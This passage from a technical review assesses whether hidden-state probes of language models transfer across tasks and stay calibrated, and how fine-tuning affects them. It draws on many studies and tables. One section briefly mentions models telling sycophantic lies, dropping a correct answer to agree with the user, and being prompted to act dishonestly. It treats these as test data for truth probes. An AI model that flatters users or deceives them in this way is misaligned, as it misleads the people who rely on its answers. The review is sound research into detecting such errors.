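With the values Armstrong and colleagues report for ARC, this is about 0.6 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.4 for Llama-3.2-1B. The biology direction came from even fewer examples, between 10 and 30. Cosines near 0.1 still suggest that the tasks differ, but by less than comparing them with 1 would imply.

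The ARC direction didn't help choose among answers the model wrote itself. When Armstrong and colleagues used it to choose among five generated answers to each TriviaQA question, 35.3% of the chosen answers were correct, compared with 36.0% of the model's default answers. Choosing a correct answer whenever one was available would have reached 46.7%. They blame the difference in format, since ARC options are short and generated answers vary in length. Cho and colleagues' detector also did much worse on generated answers than on supplied ones.

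Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, avoided differences in answer format by reading the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. They trained difference-of-means probes on TriviaQA and applied them without retraining to five other datasets. These are the AUROCs:

| Model | TriviaQA | Birth years | Cities | Simple sums | Olympic medals | GSM8K |
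|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.722 | 0.732 | 0.858 | 0.680 | 0.534 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 | 0.708 | 0.880 | 0.835 | 0.770 | 0.499 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.758 | 0.800 | 0.842 | 0.837 | 0.586 | 0.601 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.735 | 0.825 | 0.879 | 0.847 | 0.638 | 0.552 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.796 | 0.760 | 0.880 | 0.782 | 0.645 | 0.579 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.734 | 0.680 | 0.840 | 0.844 | 0.670 | 0.578 |

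Probes trained on TriviaQA transferred well to birth years, the countries of cities and sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?", but they were close to chance on GSM8K's word problems. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual and arithmetic correctness have different directions, but the probes' success on simple sums doesn't fit that explanation. The dividing line is more likely whether a question needs several steps of reasoning. Probes trained on GSM8K predicted success there reasonably well, so the hidden states contain a usable signal that the TriviaQA direction doesn't capture. Training on more TriviaQA questions didn't help.

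A question-only control makes the successful transfers more convincing. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the same labels from OpenAI's text embeddings of the questions. It beat the hidden-state probe on TriviaQA for five of the six models, but did worse on birth years, cities and sums for all six. So the probe must use information that transfers better than what the embeddings capture about a question.

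The probe may be detecting familiarity. Among birth-year questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly, the probe scored those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein highest. Wrong answers with high scores were often off by only one or a few years. A probe that detects whether a model has learned about a person would produce this pattern. As Lu's conflict cases show, transfer alone can't establish that a probe detects correctness.

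### Transfer between programming tasks

Correctness is more clearly defined for programs, because a program either passes its tests or doesn't. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b write programs and then judge, yes or no, whether each program was correct. They trained linear probes on the hidden state just before the verdict to predict either whether the program was correct or whether the verdict was correct. The problems came from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, and BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that call software libraries. The arrows in the table point from the training benchmark to the test benchmark.

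| Target and model | Contest → contest | Contest → practical | Practical → practical | Practical → contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, Qwen3-Coder | 0.699 | 0.480 | 0.639 | 0.516 |
| Verdict, gpt-oss | 0.829 | 0.478 | 0.507 | 0.476 |
| Program, Qwen3-Coder | 0.844 | 0.656 | 0.688 | 0.697 |
| Program, gpt-oss | 0.793 | 0.575 | 0.649 | 0.690 |

Probes for the verdict fell to about chance on the other benchmark. The most striking drop was for gpt-oss, from an AUROC of 0.829 to 0.478, and its probe may have learned little more than that gpt-oss rejects too many good contest solutions. The model accepted only 45% of its programs on contest problems, although 80% passed their tests. The rates that Campos and colleagues report for one split of the data imply that a yes was right about 89% of the time and a no only about 27%. A probe that detected only which verdict the model was about to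 give would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.81. On the practical tasks, a yes was right about 59% of the time and a no 64%, so the same probe would score about 0.47. Both figures are close to the real probe's results.

Probes for the program transferred better, but largely because they detected hard problems. When Campos and colleagues tested Qwen3-Coder on contest problems in Python, C++ and Java, a probe given only the problem reached an AUROC of 0.891, compared with 0.886 for one also given the program. Including the program did help for gpt-oss, but the signal about the program itself transferred poorly. The probe's AUROC for ranking correct programs above incorrect ones for the same problem fell from 0.772 to 0.609 when the programming language changed.

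The probability of "yes", which needs no training, beat the transferred program probe in three of the four benchmark changes. For Qwen3-Coder on contest problems, it scored 0.815 and the probe scored 0.697.

### One direction, several directions or a spectrum

Some researchers think that language models have one general truth direction, and that probes fail to transfer because they also pick up irrelevant features of their training data. In support, the 2024 forum post *How well do truth probes generalise?* reports results for about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, each trained on one of 18 datasets and tested on the rest. In the middle and late layers, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% of the accuracy of the best probe trained on each test dataset. The probe that transferred best averaged 92.8%.

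A recovery of 80% may be no better than guessing. On a two-way question, guessing is right half the time, so if the best direct probe reaches only 62%, guessing recovers 81% of its accuracy. The author replied to a similar objection that the direct probes' accuracies looked sensible, but the post doesn't list them all. Also, 64% of the middle- and late-layer probes recovered less than 80%.

Poulis and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the directions for arithmetic and facts are partly shared. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on sums with one operation separated true statements about cities from false ones with an average AUROC of 0.96, which is too high for the directions to be entirely separate.

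They also show that probing the wrong layer can make one direction look like several. At layer 7, a direction whose meaning reverses under negation accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and a general truth direction for only about 10%. By layer 12, each accounted for about a third, and in later layers the general direction dominated. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma report a similar change in *How Context Shapes Truth*, where the truth directions for statements with and without added context are roughly perpendicular in early layers and converge in the middle ones.

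But the choice of layer doesn't explain every failure. Poulis and colleagues wrote statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82 at the same layer. The longer lists therefore had a linear signal that the direction learned from the easier task didn't capture. For sums with three operations, even a probe trained on those sums reached only 0.59 when the model was instructed to assess correctness, so there was hardly any linear signal for a transferred probe to detect.

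Azizian and colleagues argue for separate, task-dependent directions, which explains why biology and mathematics are isolated and why TriviaQA probes fail on GSM8K. Luo, Peng and colleagues, in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, trace truthfulness signals both to the flow of information from question to answer and to evidence in the generated answer alone. Tasks that rely on these sources to different degrees could plausibly produce different probes. But separate directions don't explain why probes work across many kinds of factual question, or why probes trained on sums transfer to cities.

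Ying and colleagues propose that general directions, narrow directions and directions shared by a few domains coexist. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes transferred well among five kinds of statement (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics), but the same probes scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model drops its original answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the domains still did well on each.

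One study separated general from narrow directions by training a probe on all domains, deleting the part of each hidden state along the probe's direction, and training again. The first general direction classified between 85% and 100% of examples correctly in every domain. After removing several general directions, the study still found others that worked in one domain and were near chance elsewhere. This is good evidence that narrow directions exist alongside general ones.

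It is less clear that the broad directions represent a single idea of truth. Azizian and colleagues trained one probe on all seven of their tasks and made another by adding together the weights of seven dedicated probes, one for each task. Both did only slightly worse than the dedicated probes. They interpret this as evidence for separate directions that can be added without interfering with each other, but Ying and colleagues interpret success after joint training as evidence for a general direction.

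The angle formula helps to judge between these readings. If seven directions are perpendicular and equal in length, their sum has a cosine of 1/√7, or 0.38, with each. With δ = 2 and equal spread, AUROC would fall from 0.92 to 0.70, which is much more than a slight loss. So either the seven directions overlap, or the hidden states for one task vary little along the other tasks' directions. Overlap would support partial sharing, while little variation would mean a joint probe can succeed by storing several unrelated rules in one set of weights.

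In one of Ying and colleagues' datasets, the prompts told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so true statements counted as lies. A probe trained on this data scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, as one would expect when the labels partly reverse the meaning of the direction. A joint probe that succeeds on both this data and ordinary statements must use something besides literal truth, such as whether a statement is what the prompt calls for.

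The spectrum account fits the most results, partly because a mixture of broad and narrow directions is compatible with almost any pattern of transfer. The account doesn't predict which tasks will share a direction. Applied to the retained-calibration claim, it implies that a single success on a new dataset is weak evidence of general uncertainty, since the two datasets may just share a narrow direction.

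### Training on more tasks

Azizian and colleagues found that training a probe on several tasks, which should make it less dependent on one dataset's peculiarities, did not make it transfer well to a new task. They trained on six of their seven tasks and tested on the seventh, and AUROC dropped substantially whichever task they held out. Combining the weights of the other six tasks' probes, in proportions chosen using labels from the seventh task, also did worse than a probe trained on that task. A set of 16 small neural networks, with a further layer to choose among them for each input, did no better than one linear probe trained on the same six tasks.

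In *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, Ha and Vo (2025) compared probes trained on one dataset with probes trained on two, using Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. In nine comparisons, training on both datasets changed AUROC by −0.010 to +0.019 relative to training on the better one alone. For Llama2-7B, the AUROC on SWAG, a set of questions about everyday situations, was 0.776 when the probe was trained on SWAG and 0.548 when it was trained on MMLU and a reading-comprehension set.

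*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) reached a more optimistic conclusion after training on more than 40 datasets. According to Ying and colleagues' summary, its single-dataset probes lost about 25% accuracy on new data, while training on the diverse set gave robust transfer. Six datasets may be too few to find a universal direction. But a set of 40 is also more likely to include a task similar to the test task, so the improvement could come from better coverage instead. Holding out a whole kind of task, such as all mathematics or all code, would help distinguish these explanations.

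Breadth within a single dataset also seems to help. Of the datasets Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used for training, TriviaQA gave the best transfer overall, probably because its questions cover so many subjects. Probes trained on narrower datasets, such as cities, transferred well only some of the time.

### Features that do not depend on the dataset

Ha and Vo also gave their probes features that have the same meaning in different datasets. For multiple-choice questions, these were the four answer probabilities in descending order and their entropy. For short answers, they were the average and maximum, across tokens, of negative log probability and entropy. These features improved transfer in most cases but made it worse in some, where the classifier gave them too little weight compared with the hidden states. Keeping only the 300 hidden-state dimensions most correlated with correctness,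 out of 4,096, sometimes increased the benefit.

This is a sensible way to try to catch errors, but it is flawed as evidence that calibration is retained, because the added features come from the model's output. A fair test would measure how much hidden states improve on those features on the new task.

To find a more general signal, Campos and colleagues learned a six-dimensional subspace of the hidden state such that copying its contents from one judgement into another also transferred the yes-or-no verdict. A probe restricted to this subspace should be less able to use incidental features of the data. When the programming language changed, it predicted whether Qwen3-Coder's verdicts were right with an average AUROC of 0.728, compared with 0.668 for a probe on the full hidden state. Three random six-dimensional subspaces did much worse, so having few dimensions doesn't alone explain the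 improvement. For gpt-oss, however, the restricted probe scored 0.646 and the full one 0.668. The method did not beat the best simpler methods at predicting whether the programs themselves were correct.

A cautious threshold can limit how many wrong answers a probe accepts when it transfers poorly. Azizian and colleagues used conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from labelled examples, aiming to accept at most 30% of wrong answers on an unseen task. The standard version accepted 25% on average, but 47% at the 80th percentile of their test runs. A version designed for multiple tasks lowered these figures to 9% and 23%, but it accepted only 24% of the right answers, compared with 52% for the probe's default threshold.

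## Checking whose calibration a trained probe measures

Transfer experiments mostly report AUROC, but the retained-calibration claim is about probabilities, and its supporters usually cite a low ECE. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), for instance, tests probes on data like their training data, reports ECEs below 0.1 and AUROCs above 0.7, and concludes that reasoning models encode whether their answers are correct. The AUROCs support this conclusion, but the ECEs add very little, because training on right-or-wrong labels pushes a probe towards calibrated outputs whatever the hidden states contain.

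### How training calibrates a probe

Researchers usually fit a probe by minimising the log loss, which for one answer is

−[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

where p is the probe's output and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Take a group of answers that the probe can't tell apart, so that it has to give them all the same p, and suppose a share r of them is right. The average loss for the group is −r log p − (1 − r) log(1 − p). Its derivative is (p − r)/[p(1 − p)], which is zero only when p = r. Training therefore pushes the output for each group towards the share of right answers in that group. If the probe can't tell any answers apart, the whole training set is one group, and the best output is the model's overall accuracy every time. On similar data that constant has an ECE of about 0 and an AUROC of 0.5.

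Getting a calibrated probability out of a hidden state is trivial, because any score can be calibrated by replacing each of its values with the share of right answers at that value. This works even for a model with random weights, such as Wang's baseline. Models differ in how well the resulting probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones.

ECE even favours probes that don't separate them. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that the calibration error is at least the gap between a predictor's average output and the accuracy. A predictor that gives every answer that same average output has an error exactly equal to the gap, so flattening a probe's scores into their average can never raise its ECE. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, show that the calibration measures known before their own shared this flaw.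 In one of their examples, the true probabilities of many events are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who always says 0.5 gets an ECE near 0. One who gives the exact probabilities gets at least 1/3 if each distinct forecast counts as its own bin. (Wider bins remove most of this penalty.)

The same thing happens with real probes. These are some of Ha and Vo's results for Llama2-7B, where RACE is a reading-comprehension set:

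| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | SWAG | 0.776 | 0.125 |
| RACE | RACE | 0.746 | 0.081 |
| SWAG | RACE | 0.520 | 0.014 |
| RACE | SWAG | 0.534 | 0.022 |
| MMLU | SWAG | 0.547 | 0.013 |

The probes that could barely tell right answers from wrong ones had by far the lowest ECEs. (Ha and Vo used random forests, which fit squared error instead of log loss, but squared error also has its minimum at p = r.)

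Very low accuracy also makes a low ECE easy to achieve. On SimpleQA, where Qwen3-14B was right only 6.6% of the time, Xi and colleagues' probe had an ECE of 0.075, about a ninth of the 0.661 for the model's stated confidence. But a predictor that always outputs 0 would have an ECE of 0.066. The Brier score is a better guide because it can be compared with that of a constant prediction. Always outputting the true accuracy π gives a Brier score of π(1 − π). On EntityQuestions, where Qwen3-14B was right 26.7% of the time, this baseline is 0.196, and the probe scored 0.097. The probe was therefore clearly using information in the hidden states about individual answers or questions on this set.

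### How calibration breaks on new data

A probe can lose its calibration and still rank answers as well as before. Suppose a probe is trained on 500 right and 500 wrong answers and outputs only 0.7 or 0.3. In the new data, only 200 of 1,000 answers are right. As in training, the probe gives 0.7 to 70% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. That is 140 right answers and 240 wrong ones, so only about 37% of the answers scored 0.7 are right.

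| Probe's output | Training: right | Training: wrong | Share right | New: right | New: wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 350 | 150 | 70% | 140 | 240 | 37% |
| 0.3 | 150 | 350 | 30% | 60 | 560 | 10% |

AUROC is 0.70 in both cases, but ECE goes from 0 to 0.25. A score of 0.70 should now be about 0.37, and the odds give the same figure for any probe. By Bayes' theorem,

odds after seeing the score = odds before × P(score | right) / P(score | wrong)

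In the balanced data, the odds that an answer is correct are 1 before seeing the score. A calibrated score of 0.70 raises them to 0.70/0.30 = 2.33, so it multiplies the odds by 2.33. In the new data, the odds start at 0.20/0.80 = 0.25, so the same score raises them to 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.583, which is a probability of 0.583/1.583, or 0.37.

The calculation assumes that only the proportions of right and wrong answers differ between the two sets, and that the distribution of scores within each group stays the same. Statisticians call this label shift. Under this assumption, subtracting log 4 from w·h + b fully restores the calibration. This changes the constant b but not the weights w, so part of b reflects how often the answers in the training set were right, which the researcher may have fixed by balancing the data.

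A harder kind of shift changes how often the model is right at a given score. The invented probe that detects only the topic outputs 0.8 for science and 0.3 for history. Suppose a new set has equal numbers of science and history questions, and the model gets 50% of the science and 60% of the history right. The probe's scores are then 0.30 too high on science and 0.30 too low on history, so its ECE is 0.30. Its AUROC falls from 0.75 to 0.45. The model's overall accuracy is still 55%, as in training, so comparing the two accuracies would not reveal the problem, and a base-rate correction would change nothing.

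Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can guarantee calibration on new data without labels from it, unless one assumes something about how the data changed. They imagine two sets of answers that look identical until someone checks them, but 25% are correct in one set and 75% in the other. Any method has to output the same number for both, so it is off by at least 0.25 on one of them.

They also tested how often the label-shift assumption holds. They asked language models to state, from 0 to 1, how likely another model's answer was to be right, on eight kinds of task including school mathematics, programming and summarisation. The same statistics apply to probe scores. When they changed only the share of right answers, a base-rate correction that estimated the new share from unlabelled scores improved the average Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214. A correction given the new share improved it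 to 0.173. In 448 transfers between the real tasks, the correction using the estimated share did worse than no correction 49% of the time. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) reports better results from a similar correction, but its experiment created the shift by resampling the classes, which makes the assumption true.

Frozen predictors mostly do poorly on new tasks. Xi and colleagues' probe, trained on TriviaQA, could still rank answers to MATH-500 mathematics problems, but its probabilities were no longer usable. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained models to predict when a security filter makes a mistake, and the best had an average ECE of 0.206 on 13 held-out datasets. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) probed whether a video model had seen enough of a clip to answer, and ECE rose from 0.10–0.14 on familiar data to 0.81 on an outside benchmark. The probe's accuracy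 on that benchmark was 0.138 with the original threshold and 0.868 with one chosen on the new data. This improvement is weak evidence that the signal survived, because reversing every original decision would already give 0.862.

Poor calibration on new data doesn't refute the retained-calibration claim, though, because calibration depends on which questions are tested. Even a tuned model that represented its own uncertainty could be overconfident on questions picked because they mislead it. Staying calibrated when accuracy changes is more informative, because a constant score can't do it. Xi and colleagues' probe stayed calibrated on EntityQuestions despite much lower accuracy, so their result is harder to dismiss than most.

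### A forecasting model and its probes

Sarfati and colleagues studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B further trained with reinforcement learning to forecast news events. The model reads a question and retrieved articles, reasons in writing, and gives an answer with a probability. In a test at different sampling temperatures, its stated confidence averaged about 50%, and it was right about 37% of the time.

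The probes use hidden states from many tokens, which Sarfati and colleagues tried combining in three ways: a plain average, an average with learned weights (attention pooling), and a summary of how features vary together across tokens (covariance pooling). They trained every probe with log loss on one labelled answer per training question. They compared a covariance probe at layer 21 with the model's stated confidence on 3,020 answers to 302 new questions, and ran similar tests on unfamiliar news sources and on two general-purpose models. A dash marks a figure they don't report.

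| Test | Probe AUROC | Stated AUROC | Probe ECE | Stated ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster, main test | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| Same, sports news | – | – | 0.064 | 0.089 |
| Same, Al Jazeera news | – | 0.587 | 0.140 | 0.178 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

On the main test, the probe halved the ECE but ranked answers no better than the forecaster's stated confidence did, so its whole advantage was in the scale of its probabilities. Answers that the forecaster gave 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those it gave 0.75 were right 44% of the time, while confidence below 0.5 was nearly calibrated. A single rising curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy could correct most of this error. The researchers could have fitted one with the labels they used to train the probe, but in the forecasting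 tests they left stated confidence as it was. They point out that they didn't recalibrate the probe either, but its training had already calibrated it against those labels. They explain in their appendix that log loss is what makes the probe calibrated.

Calibration also depended heavily on the type of probe. Attention probes ranked answers about as well as covariance probes but were persistently overconfident. Both types read the same hidden states, so the difference in calibration must come from the probes. The researchers also picked the covariance probe from a grid of results on the test questions, which probably inflates its score slightly.

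The probe was still better calibrated than stated confidence on unfamiliar news, but its relative advantage was smaller. Its ECE was 47% of stated confidence's ECE on the main test, 72% on sports and 79% on Al Jazeera. On sports, the probe's calibration got worse while that of stated confidence stayed about the same. Some of the probe's original advantage seems to have come from fitting the kind of question it trained on.

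The GLM models offer potentially better evidence because their probes also had higher AUROCs, but the reasoning that the probes read often contained a draft of the answer or a stated probability. Sarfati and colleagues repeated the comparison on answers without such leaks. For GLM-4.5-Air, the probe's AUROC was still 0.110 higher (95% interval 0.069 to 0.149). Probes trained on shuffled labels were near chance, and the length of the reasoning didn't explain the result. For GLM-4.7-Flash, only 423 of the 2,960 answers were usable, and the advantage was 0.055 (−0.006 to 0.111). They suggest interpreting the Flash result mainly as a difference in calibration, but training on labels can produce that difference by itself. The GLM-4.5-Air result is the one that suggests the hidden states held information that stated confidence lacked.

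For mathematics they did recalibrate the competing signals, which included stated confidence and token probabilities. They used isotonic regression, which fits the best non-decreasing curve from confidence to accuracy. They trained probes on about 4,000 problems from MATH and tested them on 580 answers to harder competition problems. The models were Qwen3-8B and the same model after DCPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains reasoning and stated confidence separately.

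| Model | Probe AUROC | Best other AUROC | Probe ECE | Best other ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.894 | 0.752 | 0.083 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3-8B after DCPO | 0.929 | 0.865 | 0.143 | 0.125 |

After DCPO, recalibrated stated confidence had a lower ECE than the probe, although the probe still ranked answers better. (The paper gives the difference in ECE as 0.040, which doesn't match the two ECE values it reports.) For the original Qwen3-8B, the probe did better on both measures, but it was compared only with token probabilities, not stated confidence.

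The probe does well on both models, but Sarfati and colleagues warn against concluding that training left the internal signal unchanged. The probe's training problems overlapped with those used to train the DCPO model, so similar probe scores don't show that the two models represent correctness in the same way. Sarfati and colleagues are less cautious about the forecaster, whose overconfidence they call "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". The equal AUROCs on the main test give little support for that claim, since they are consistent with a model whose stated confidence contains as much information as the probe's score and only needs rescaling.

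### Giving the output the same labels

A fair comparison lets the model's output learn from the same labelled answers as the probe. Let c be an output probability or a stated confidence, and let logit(c) = log[c/(1 − c)], the logarithm of the odds. The two standard methods are

temperature scaling: σ( logit(c) / T )

Platt scaling: σ( a · logit(c) + b )

Temperature scaling fits T, and Platt scaling fits a and b, by minimising the log loss on the labelled answers. A temperature above 1 pulls every probability towards 0.5 but never past it, so temperature scaling can't turn 0.70 into 0.37. Platt scaling can, with a = 1 and b = −log 4. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) describes b as the one freedom that temperature scaling lacks. If T and a are positive, neither method changes the order of the answers, so AUROC stays the same.

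Platt scaling and training a linear probe are both logistic regression on correctness labels, but Platt scaling has one input, the model's confidence, while the probe has several thousand. Any advantage the probe has over Platt-scaled confidence must therefore come from its inputs rather than from access to labels.

In rough outline, the probe and both scaling methods should be fitted on the same labelled answers, with every setting chosen on held-out answers of the same kind and then frozen. They should then be tested on new data where the model's accuracy differs overall and within topics, and ECE, Brier score and AUROC should be reported for each method and for the best constant prediction. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) gives a reason to report more than ECE, because it found trivial recalibration methods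 that look state of the art unless papers also report a measure such as log loss. If the probe has a lower ECE than scaled confidence but the same Brier score and AUROC, the result shows very little. A lower Brier score and a higher AUROC on the new data would mean that the hidden states add information missing from the output confidence.

In a fair comparison, probes don't always have lower ECE than stated confidence, even on familiar data. When Sarfati and colleagues tested their mathematics probes on MATH-500, whose problems resemble the probes' training problems, recalibrated stated confidence could have the lower ECE. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) reached much the same conclusion about accuracy in *Cognitive Dissonance*. They compared probes with the outputs of GPT2-XL and GPT-J on three sets of factual questions, and found that the probes succeeded largely because they were better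 calibrated. They considered this unsurprising, since the probes had been trained on many examples and the outputs on none. When they fine-tuned GPT2-XL on right answers, its outputs became more accurate than the probe on two of the three sets, by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points, and 1.7 points less accurate on the third. Neither original model had gone through preference tuning, so a well-calibrated probe alongside a badly calibrated output is not a distinctive sign of preference tuning.

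The case for probes is stronger under distribution shift. Xi and colleagues argue that rescaling stated confidence transfers poorly, and their figures make this plausible. If Qwen3-14B's calibration errors were all overconfidence, its average stated confidence was about 0.91 on TriviaQA and 0.80 on EntityQuestions. A curve fitted on TriviaQA would then have to be very steep to turn that 11-point drop in confidence into the 46-point drop in accuracy. They also fine-tuned a model to state the probe's scores as its confidence, and report that this beat recalibrated stated confidence. However, their main ECE comparison is between a fitted probe and raw stated confidence.

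Afrin and Shihab's results show that the choice of scaling method matters in such a test. Temperature scaling fitted on one task improved the average Brier score on another by 0.147 and made it worse in 13% of transfers. Platt scaling improved it by only 0.052 and made it worse in 34%. In a fifth of the Platt fits, the slope a was nearly 0, so the method assigned every answer on the new task the same probability, equal to the old task's accuracy. They fitted each method on only 24 answers, which makes such failures more likely. Still, a researcher who compares a probe only with Platt scaling may be using the weaker baseline.

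### Refitting on labels from the new data

Recalibrating on a few labels from the new data usually corrects the scale of a probe's scores without changing their ranking, as it did when Xiao, Patil and colleagues moved their correctness predictor from MMLU to TriviaQA. In Afrin and Shihab's transfers, temperature scaling on 16 labelled answers from the new task improved the Brier score by 0.171 on average, more than any method fitted on the old task.

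We can learn little about the scores from the size of that improvement. The average Brier score was 0.414 before scaling and therefore about 0.243 afterwards, only slightly better than the 0.25 from always outputting 0.5. Most of the improvement could have come from pulling very confident scores towards 0.5, and the average AUROC stayed at 0.611.

Refitting the probe is sensible and easy for someone who wants to catch errors. It can't support the retained-calibration claim, because the new labels supply the calibration that the claim says is already in the model. The same labels would calibrate token probabilities, a constant, or Xiao, Patil and colleagues' predictor, which doesn't use the hidden states of the model whose correctness it predicts. Researchers who want to test the claim should therefore report the frozen probe's ECE on the new data before refitting anything.

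## Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning

A tuned model can only retain a signal that its base model already had, so the retained-calibration claim needs evidence from both models.

### Refitting, freezing and reading the same answers

The simplest comparison is to have each model answer the questions, then train a separate probe on each model's hidden states and graded answers. If both probes do well, both models' hidden states contain usable information about correctness. But refitting the probe hides any change in how the model represents that information. Suppose fine-tuning rotates every hidden state h into Rh. The base model's probe w then computes w·Rh, which may be useless, while a rotated probe Rw computes (Rw)·(Rh) = w·h, the original score. Refitting finds Rw, so AUROC stays the same.

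Applying the base model's frozen probe to the tuned model is a stricter test. If the probe still works, the old direction carries the signal in the tuned model too. If it fails, a refitted probe can help tell whether tuning destroyed the information or moved it to a different direction, as with reworded questions. Tuning could also shift every score by the same amount, as a chat template can, which would damage calibration but leave AUROC unchanged. Researchers who want to test whether the probe stays calibrated therefore need its ECE or Brier score on the tuned model, as well as its AUROC.

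Tuning also changes which answers are right, and this alone can move AUROC. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 questions, 300 are easy, 400 medium and 300 hard. The hidden states record only this difficulty level, and tuning doesn't change them. The base model gets 90%, 50% and 10% of the questions right at the three levels, and the tuned model gets 90%, 90% and 10%. A probe that ranks questions by difficulty has an AUROC of 0.84 before tuning and 0.87 after it. AUROC rises because the model's correctness on medium questions has become easier to predict, even though its hidden states are the same.

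To remove this effect, researchers can have both models read the same questions and answers and train both probes on the same labels. Any difference in score then comes from the hidden states. But at least one of the models is then reading text it didn't write, and a base model may process chat markup poorly.

The AUROCs in this table are invented. The first two rows are for probes refitted to each set of answers, and the third is for a probe trained on the base model's hidden states as it processes its own answers.

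| Hidden states and probe | Base model's answers | Tuned model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, refitted | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Tuned model, refitted | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Tuned model, frozen base probe | 0.61 | 0.64 |

When each model is tested on its own answers, the score rises from 0.78 before tuning to 0.84 after. This improvement comes from the answers, because the base model's hidden states also reach 0.84 on the tuned model's answers. A researcher who didn't run that second test might conclude that tuning had strengthened the internal signal. The frozen probe scores 0.64, so the old direction has mostly stopped working, although a refitted probe can still extract the information.

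We would expect the tie at 0.84 if the tuned model had retained the base model's information, but also if any capable model could judge these answers from the text. Probing an unrelated model of similar ability would help separate these explanations. If its hidden states also gave 0.84, then reaching that score would not require information specific to this pair of models. A score of 0.70 would be much better evidence of retention, because the base and tuned models would then probably share something from their common pretraining.

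Probes often work on text written by other models, as *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* found. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) reports that the size of the model reading the answer seems to matter more than whether that model wrote it. So if a probe on the base model works well on the tuned model's answers, that isn't by itself strong evidence that tuning preserved anything.

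### Refitted probes often improve, and frozen ones often fail

In several comparisons, probes refitted after tuning did better than probes fitted to the base model. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained truth probes on the base version of OLMo-3 and on its versions after supervised, preference and final tuning. Probes on the tuned versions had lower error at every number of training labels. Lugoloobi and colleagues fitted their success probes to four variants of Qwen2.5-7B. AUROC on MATH was 0.769 for the base model and 0.838 for the instruction-tuned one, but 0.739 for a variant distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. On GSM8K the corresponding figures were 0.666, 0.777 and 0.640. Each variant solves different problems, so the probes' labels also differ, which may explain some of these differences.

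Higher scores after tuning don't neatly fit the retained-calibration claim. If the tuned model's signal is stronger than the base model's, tuning must have added something or made the signal easier to read, so the tuned probe's score doesn't measure how much of the base model's signal survived.

*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) also found that probes reading the hidden state just before the first generated token did better after tuning, by an average of 0.08 AUROC across four model sizes. Base models tended to begin with filler words even when given the same short-answer prompt, so they often weren't about to give their answer at that position, while the tuned models were. This may explain part of the gap.

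The same paper reports a larger gap of 0.29 in favour of tuned models for an output measure, the probability of the correct option in multiple-choice questions. It concludes that much of tuning's effect lies in how hidden states are turned into outputs. However, calculating this measure requires the answer key. If a model puts nearly all its probability on one option, the correct option gets close to 1 when the model is right and close to 0 when it's wrong, so AUROC is nearly perfect however overconfident the model is. The gap may mostly reflect tuned models concentrating their probability on one option.

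Reinforcement learning can leave a refitted probe's score almost unchanged. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, planted arithmetic errors in worked solutions and trained new probes to detect them at each of 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B. For one kind of error, AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840, a spread smaller than the uncertainty in each estimate. First-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3% over the same period. They also trained a probe to distinguish early checkpoints from late ones, to check that their method could detect change. It reached 0.93 at the final answer token and was near chance at the intermediate reasoning tokens.

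This is decent evidence that the information about planted errors stayed available during that stage of training. But the earliest checkpoint came after 200 steps, so the experiment doesn't include the original base model or the model just before reinforcement learning. Bangera and Gupta also suggest that a probe trained on the base model should transfer across the checkpoints, but they didn't test this because they refitted every probe.

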